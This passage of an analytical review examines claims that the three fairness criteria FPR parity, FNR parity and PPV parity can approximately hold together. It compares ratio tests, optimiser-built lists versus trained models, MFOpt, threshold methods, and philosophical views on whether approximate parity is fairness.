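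The comparison of false negative rates (FNRs) could not have detected a problem here. Even if all 18 ill people on the list were men, the list would miss 88% of ill men and 100% of ill women, a ratio of 0.88, which is within the allowed range of 0.8 to 1.2. Whenever recall is below one in six in both groups, both FNRs are above 83%, so their ratio must fall within that range.

Rounding is not what produces the disparity in recall. Chouldechova's identity can be rearranged to give recall:

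Recall = FPR × (1−p)/p × PPV/(1−PPV)

If FPR and PPV are equal in both groups, recall must be proportional to (1−p)/p, which is 0.11 for women and 1.23 for men. Women's recall is then about one eleventh of men's, so the list passes the FPR and PPV tests by leaving out most ill women. Using the whole tolerance on FPR and PPV in women's favour, and allowing fractions of a person, raises that ratio to a little over a quarter.

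FNR parity and recall parity are equivalent when measured as differences, because a 7.2-point gap in one is a 7.2-point gap in the other. Their ratios can differ widely, though, especially when k is small. For example, FNRs of 97.7% and 90.5% have a ratio close to 1, but the corresponding recalls of 2.3% and 9.5% do not. A footnote in "The Possibility of Fairness" repeats an earlier study's statement that the two are mathematically equivalent for small populations, but they are not equivalent under the ratio test used in the experiments.

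This weakens the claim that scarcity helps fairness. Small lists do pass most easily in the data, and all fourteen partial ranges begin at 5%. But the diabetes task fails at k = 15%, where even the selection most favourable to women, among those that pass on FPR and PPV, would miss about 92% of ill women and 72% of ill men, a ratio of 1.28. Women's recall is still a little over a quarter of men's, as it was at 5%, so the longer list treats ill women no worse relative to ill men. It fails because FNR has dropped far enough for the same disparity in recall to push the FNR ratio past the limit.

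If Bell and colleagues had tested the ratio of recalls instead, the diabetes task would have failed at every k. Recall is arguably the more natural measure to compare for a programme that offers help, such as screening or tutoring, because it is the chance that a person who needs help gets a place.

### A list is not yet a model

If a passing set of people exists, Bell and colleagues write, "there also exists a model that could select those observations". Their example is a function that takes each person's row number in the data and returns yes or no.

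This is true, but such a function is a lookup table made from the known outcomes, so it can't make predictions for next year's students. A usable model has to work from features, and it treats people with the same features alike. If two patients fill in the questionnaire identically and only one is ill, the optimiser can pick whichever of them gives the required numbers, but a model based only on the questionnaire can't distinguish between them.

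"Without sacrificing" PPV should be read with the same caution, because it means that the optimiser still reaches its cap of 70% after the fairness constraints are added. Nobody trained a model and measured its precision before and after. The optimiser has all the true labels, so it can easily swap one true positive for another. A real model may have to give up a case it predicts with fairly high confidence for one that is less certain.

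Than's theorems concern the gap between a rule that exists and one that can be learned. One theorem shows that even where a flawless rule exists, no learning method can guarantee from a finite sample that it will come close to that rule in every possible population. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how a model would do on Ukrainian exams. It is also weaker on fairness than Than suggests, since the proven lower bound on the ratio of the groups' errors is 1/4, where 1 is parity.

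Another of Than's results is easier to apply. If no available model can get below a certain error rate for one group, then equal error rates require at least that much error for every group. Suppose the best available model is wrong about 30% of rural students but could be wrong about only 10% of urban ones. Equalising the rates then means raising the error for urban students to at least 30%. This problem doesn't arise for the optimiser because it doesn't use features.

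Once we know that many feasible models exist, Bell and colleagues ask, "how do we find such a model?", and does having many make it easier to find one? They describe both questions as beyond the scope of the paper, but mention one existing algorithm that searches for such models. Elsewhere they conclude more confidently from the experiments that practitioners will nearly always have some chance of meeting all three criteria with one model, although the experiments do not estimate how large that chance is.

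The optimiser's failures are more conclusive than its successes. If an optimiser that knows every true outcome can't find a list that meets the fairness criteria at a given k and PPV, no model can do so on the same data, however good its features. Bell and colleagues offer their code as a tool for checking in advance whether a fair model is feasible, but it is better for ruling out a combination of targets than for establishing that a team will reach it.

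## How others have read the claim

Bell and colleagues showed that lists meeting three criteria at once often exist, but they did not show how a team would find a model that produces one. Other researchers had worked on that problem earlier, and some have returned to it since. Most of the later literature responds to the impossibility theorem rather than to "The Possibility of Fairness".

### Finding such models

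Bell and colleagues build partly on work from LinkedIn. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) also doubted the theorem's practical force and wrote a program, MFOpt, that changes the scores of a finished model. MFOpt is meant to achieve demographic parity (the groups receive each score equally often), equalized odds (FPR parity and FNR parity together) and predictive parity. Bell and colleagues require one fewer criterion.

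MFOpt sorts people into bins by score. For each group, it calculates what share of each bin to move to another bin, so that all the gaps stay within set limits and the scores change as little as possible. Predictive parity makes this hard to solve, because moving people changes both the number of positive cases in a bin and the number of people in it. Hsu and colleagues rewrote the problem so that standard software can find a solution and prove how close it is to the best one.

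They compared MFOpt with two rival methods on people who were not in the training data. During training, the solver's target was half the original model's gap or half the rival's, whichever was smaller. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, measures how much predictive power remains.

| | First comparison, before and after | Second comparison, before and after |
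|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.747 → 0.747 | 0.832 → 0.831 |
| Demographic parity gap | 1.2 → 0.9 points | 2.1 → 1.1 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 2.7 → 1.7 points | 3.3 → 1.4 points |
| Predictive parity gap | 10.9 → 9.9 points | 14.7 → 15.5 points |

The model loses almost no predictive power, and the first two gaps shrink. The gap in predictive parity, the criterion at the centre of the COMPAS dispute, barely changes. Hsu and colleagues report that their results for predictive parity were the least consistent. They suspect the cause is the type of model they used, whose scores often don't match how often the outcomes actually occur.

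All the gaps in the table are for the worst single bin, which makes them hard to compare with Bell and colleagues' tolerances. With ten bins, a gap of 1.4 points in each of the top five could add up to 7 points for a cutoff halfway down. The predictive parity figure, however, may be larger than the difference in PPV over a whole list.

The other main precedent is a study of four programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, built models to choose:

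- 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental-health outreach to keep them out of jail
- apartment buildings in San Jose, California, for safety inspections
- 10,000 students in San Salvador at risk of dropping out
- 1,000 classroom funding requests likely to fail on the website DonorsChoose (a hypothetical programme using real data)

Without a correction, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail programme, and the disparity reached 250% among the students. The researchers gave each group its own cutoff, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the list the same length, and applied the cutoffs to data from a later period. The disparities shrank considerably, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

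In one respect this is stronger evidence than the optimiser's lists, because trained models made the predictions without access to the outcomes. But the study measured precision over the whole list, so it shows that one parity can be achieved with little loss of precision, not that three can hold together. Rodolfa and colleagues also compared ratios of recall rather than FNR, and the diabetes list would have failed that recall test. Bell and colleagues took up the study's suggestion that scarcity reduces the accuracy lost to fairness, but they did not adopt recall as the measure.

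Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, returned to exact equality and asked which criteria can hold together. They mention Bell and colleagues but wrongly describe their experiments as measuring how fairness constraints affect accuracy. Their own study covers seven criteria: equal FPR, FNR, PPV, accuracy and false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who have the outcome), demographic parity, and treatment equality (the same ratio of missed cases to wrong flags). They count a combination as possible if every cell of both groups' tables can still vary, over a range of unequal prevalences.

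All 21 pairs pass this test. Of the 35 possible triples, only five do, and no set of four does:

| Criteria that can hold exactly | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| FPR, FNR, accuracy | FPR and FNR are the same number |
| FPR, FNR, demographic parity | The flags carry no information about the outcome |
| FNR, PPV, treatment equality | The third follows from the first two |
| FPR, false omission rate, treatment equality | The third follows from the first two |
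| PPV, false omission rate, accuracy | Solutions exist for some pairs of prevalences |

An earlier version, *Maximal Fairness* (2023), gave the same count. The combination of FPR, FNR and PPV is not among the possible ones, as Chouldechova's identity requires, but the version with accuracy is. The second row shows that a possible combination isn't necessarily useful, which Defrance and De Bie also say.

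They also warn that even when two measures are compatible, equalizing both can leave one group with much less accurate predictions. They found this for FPR and PPV at the prevalences of the COMPAS data. The same happens in groups A and B, where an FPR of 11.0% and a PPV of 70% in both groups give an accuracy of 80.3% in A and 68.8% in B. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, who don't ask for exact equality.

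*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives more direct evidence on trained models. Narla, an independent researcher who works from Chouldechova's version of the theorem, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that sets separate cutoffs for each group. The tests covered 21 combinations of model and task, from criminal justice to farm loans. In one round, the target was equalized odds, which amounts to two of Bell and colleagues' three criteria.

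Narla's published figures can be compared with the tolerances discussed earlier. The larger of the gaps in recall and FPR was within 5 points in three of the 21 cases before the adjustment and in seven after it. It was within 10 points in seven cases before and ten after. So a standard tool with only two criteria to meet missed even the loosest tolerance in 11 of the 21 cases. Six of those 11 failures involve COMPAS or census data, where groups of fewer than 30 people in the test set distort the gaps. The tool's failure to find a fair model in the 11 cases doesn't prove that none existed.

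In another round, the tool aimed at demographic parity. It narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 cases that started above 20 points, and in 13 of 14 once Narla left out the tiny groups. In three of the four cases that started below 5 points, it widened the gap. One apparent success came from the loan data. A model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest, and afterwards it flagged them about equally. But it now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, when only 20% default. (Part of the rise comes from a change in what the tool optimises, not from the fairness constraint.)

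### What has to be given up

"Abundant" is a statement about how many combinations of error rates pass, not about how well the passing models predict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which responds to the impossibility theorem and not to Bell and colleagues, puts a limit on the second quantity. It measures predictive signal as recall minus FPR, which is 0 for a model that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. For yes-or-no decisions, the limit is

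recall − FPR ≤ (s + e)/d

where s is the gap between the groups in the share of people flagged, e is the larger of the gaps in recall and FPR, and d is the difference in prevalence. The reason is simple. A model that detects the outcome will flag more people in the group where the outcome is more common, unless it makes more mistakes in one of the groups.

In group A, recall is 60% and FPR is 11.0%, so the signal is 0.49. If s and e must each stay within a tolerance, the limit on the signal is as follows:

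| Tolerance | Prevalences 10 points apart | Prevalences 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 points | 1 (no limit) | 0.50 |
| 10 points | 1 (no limit) | 1 (no limit) |

An ordinary model can therefore meet a 5-point tolerance, although only just when prevalences are 20 points apart. It cannot meet a 2-point tolerance in either case. This agrees fairly well with the grid counts, where there were many solutions at 5 points and few at 2.

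The agreement is only rough because the limit covers selection rates and error rates but not PPV. With PPV included, parity also becomes harder to achieve as the difference in prevalence grows. In the running example, the FPR gap of 6.1 points would grow to 14.7 if group B's prevalence were 50%. But better prediction has opposite effects in the two settings. A perfect model satisfies FPR, FNR and PPV parity exactly, yet it violates demographic parity by the full difference in prevalence. Someone who wants to meet Bell and colleagues' three criteria therefore has a reason to look for more predictive information, even though equalizing selection rates would require giving some up.

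*The Pokémon Theorem* also shows how to reach the theoretical frontier. Its method draws a cutoff for each group at random from a calculated set of probabilities, and the results stay close to the frontier on held-out data from three datasets. Most of the existing methods it was compared with, which try to remove group information from the data, fall well below the frontier, losing more predictive signal than the chosen level of fairness requires.

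Under the broader theorem that gives the paper its name, if the data of two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another, even when prevalences are equal. This is a good reason not to treat three passed tests as proof of fairness. But the failed test may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about, because the theorem applies to any difference between the groups' data, whether or not it harms anyone.

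### Whether approximate parity is fairness

The most sympathetic reading of Bell and colleagues comes from Dai and Xiao's position paper *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which cites them as evidence that the conflict is smaller in practice than impossibility results imply. It credits them with experiments on 18 real-world datasets, but they used five. Dai and Xiao want developers to keep conflicting measures because each one reflects someone's idea of fairness. A team that optimises only PPV and FNR, for example, ignores the people who care about FPR. They also think that conflicting goals stop a model from exploiting the quirks of a single measure, though one of their main examples comes from image analysis.

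Dai and Xiao call for research on "tolerance bands", which is close to Bell and colleagues' proposal. But Bell and colleagues want to show that the conflict between fairness measures mostly disappears at realistic tolerances, while Dai and Xiao think it reflects real disagreement among people and is worth preserving. If Dai and Xiao are right, a band wide enough to satisfy every measure could hide that disagreement.

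Neither paper settles how wide the band should be. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 American employment guidelines, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Bell and colleagues' ratio test has the same lower limit, but the four-fifths rule concerns who gets hired, not error rates or precision. Narla notes that American lending law doesn't adopt the rule.

Stoyanovich had approached the theorem from moral philosophy two years before the FAccT paper. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, interpret the impossibility results as "the incompatibility between different value systems". They distinguish formal equality of opportunity, under which the best-qualified person wins whatever their background, from substantive equality, under which people must also have had a fair chance to become qualified. They connect the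 formal view with tests that are equally valid for every group, and they treat demographic parity and equalized odds as attempts to put the philosopher John Rawls's substantive view into practice. They say a developer faced with the theorem should choose between criteria or trade them off for moral reasons that he or she can state.

Tolerating small gaps between groups can sometimes make it unnecessary to choose between formal and substantive equality. Suppose more students in group B are at risk of failing because their schools are worse. A supporter of formal equality may accept a higher FPR in B as long as flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups. A supporter of substantive equality will see the difference in prevalence as part of the injustice and object to the extra wrong flags. In the adjusted model, where PPV differs by 5 points and FPR by 2.3, both might be satisfied.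 If the gaps were three times as large, they would be arguing about values again, and they may disagree from the start about how large a gap is acceptable.

Other objections apply however small the allowed gap is. Rodolfa and colleagues' method and ThresholdOptimizer use separate cutoffs, so two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their group. MFOpt also adjusts scores by group. One version of the formal view, which Arif Khan and colleagues call "fairness through blindness", excludes group membership from the decision. Its supporters would object to these methods even if they closed every gap. Bell and colleagues themselves write that the choice of a fairness measure depends on value judgements. Their result is most useful to people who already accept several measures and care mainly about the size of the gaps.

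Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that gaps between groups in FPR, FNR and PPV are often the wrong thing to look at. His article predates the FAccT paper and addresses only the theorem, but his main example, a perfect predictor of reoffending, applies however large a gap is tolerated. The predictor makes no errors, so all these gaps are zero. If 30% of group A and 40% of group B would reoffend, it flags exactly those people, and when a flag means jail before trial, B's jail rate is a third higher than A's. Green says that where past discrimination caused the difference in prevalence, this punishes group B for having suffered that discrimination.

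Green proposes two kinds of reform outside the model. One reduces the difference in prevalence, for instance by improving access to education and housing, which lowers crime. The other reduces the stakes of being flagged, by jailing fewer people before trial or by offering support to those rated high risk. He still sees a place for ordinary fairness tests where the groups' differences don't come from social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make that hierarchy worse.

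Green's objection is strongest for bail and weaker for Bell and colleagues' tutoring programme, where flagged students get help. A perfect model would give more places to the group with more struggling students, which is roughly what Green wants from an algorithm. His argument is less useful to a school that must fill its places this year, before any wider reform has worked, because the distribution of errors still matters there.

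The philosopher Otto Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, makes a "cautiously optimistic" case that fairness is feasible over time even if it isn't today, because people can work together to remove the inequalities that feed into decisions. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, welcome the use of philosophical work on feasibility but reply that Sahlgren says very little about what it adds in general. They think feasibility has an "important but limited role" in judging whether an algorithm is fair.

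Allowing a tolerance strengthens Sahlgren's case, because partial progress against inequality then makes a fair model easier to find, well before prevalences are equal. In the running example, reducing group B's prevalence from 40% to 36% makes all three parities achievable within a 2-point tolerance. Under the exact theorem, the same reduction doesn't help, because group B's prevalence still differs from group A's 30%.

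Penn and Patty (2026) discuss the theorem and MFOpt in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, and describe a faster way to equalise prevalence for outcomes that people can choose, such as complying with a rule. In their model, people respond to the rewards and penalties attached to a flag. An institution first equalises the error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions, then adjusts the penalties until both groups comply equally often. Prevalence, FPR, FNR and PPV are then equal across the groups, but two people with the same flag may face different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty point out that fines scaled to income already work on a similar principle, but they don't recommend the scheme.
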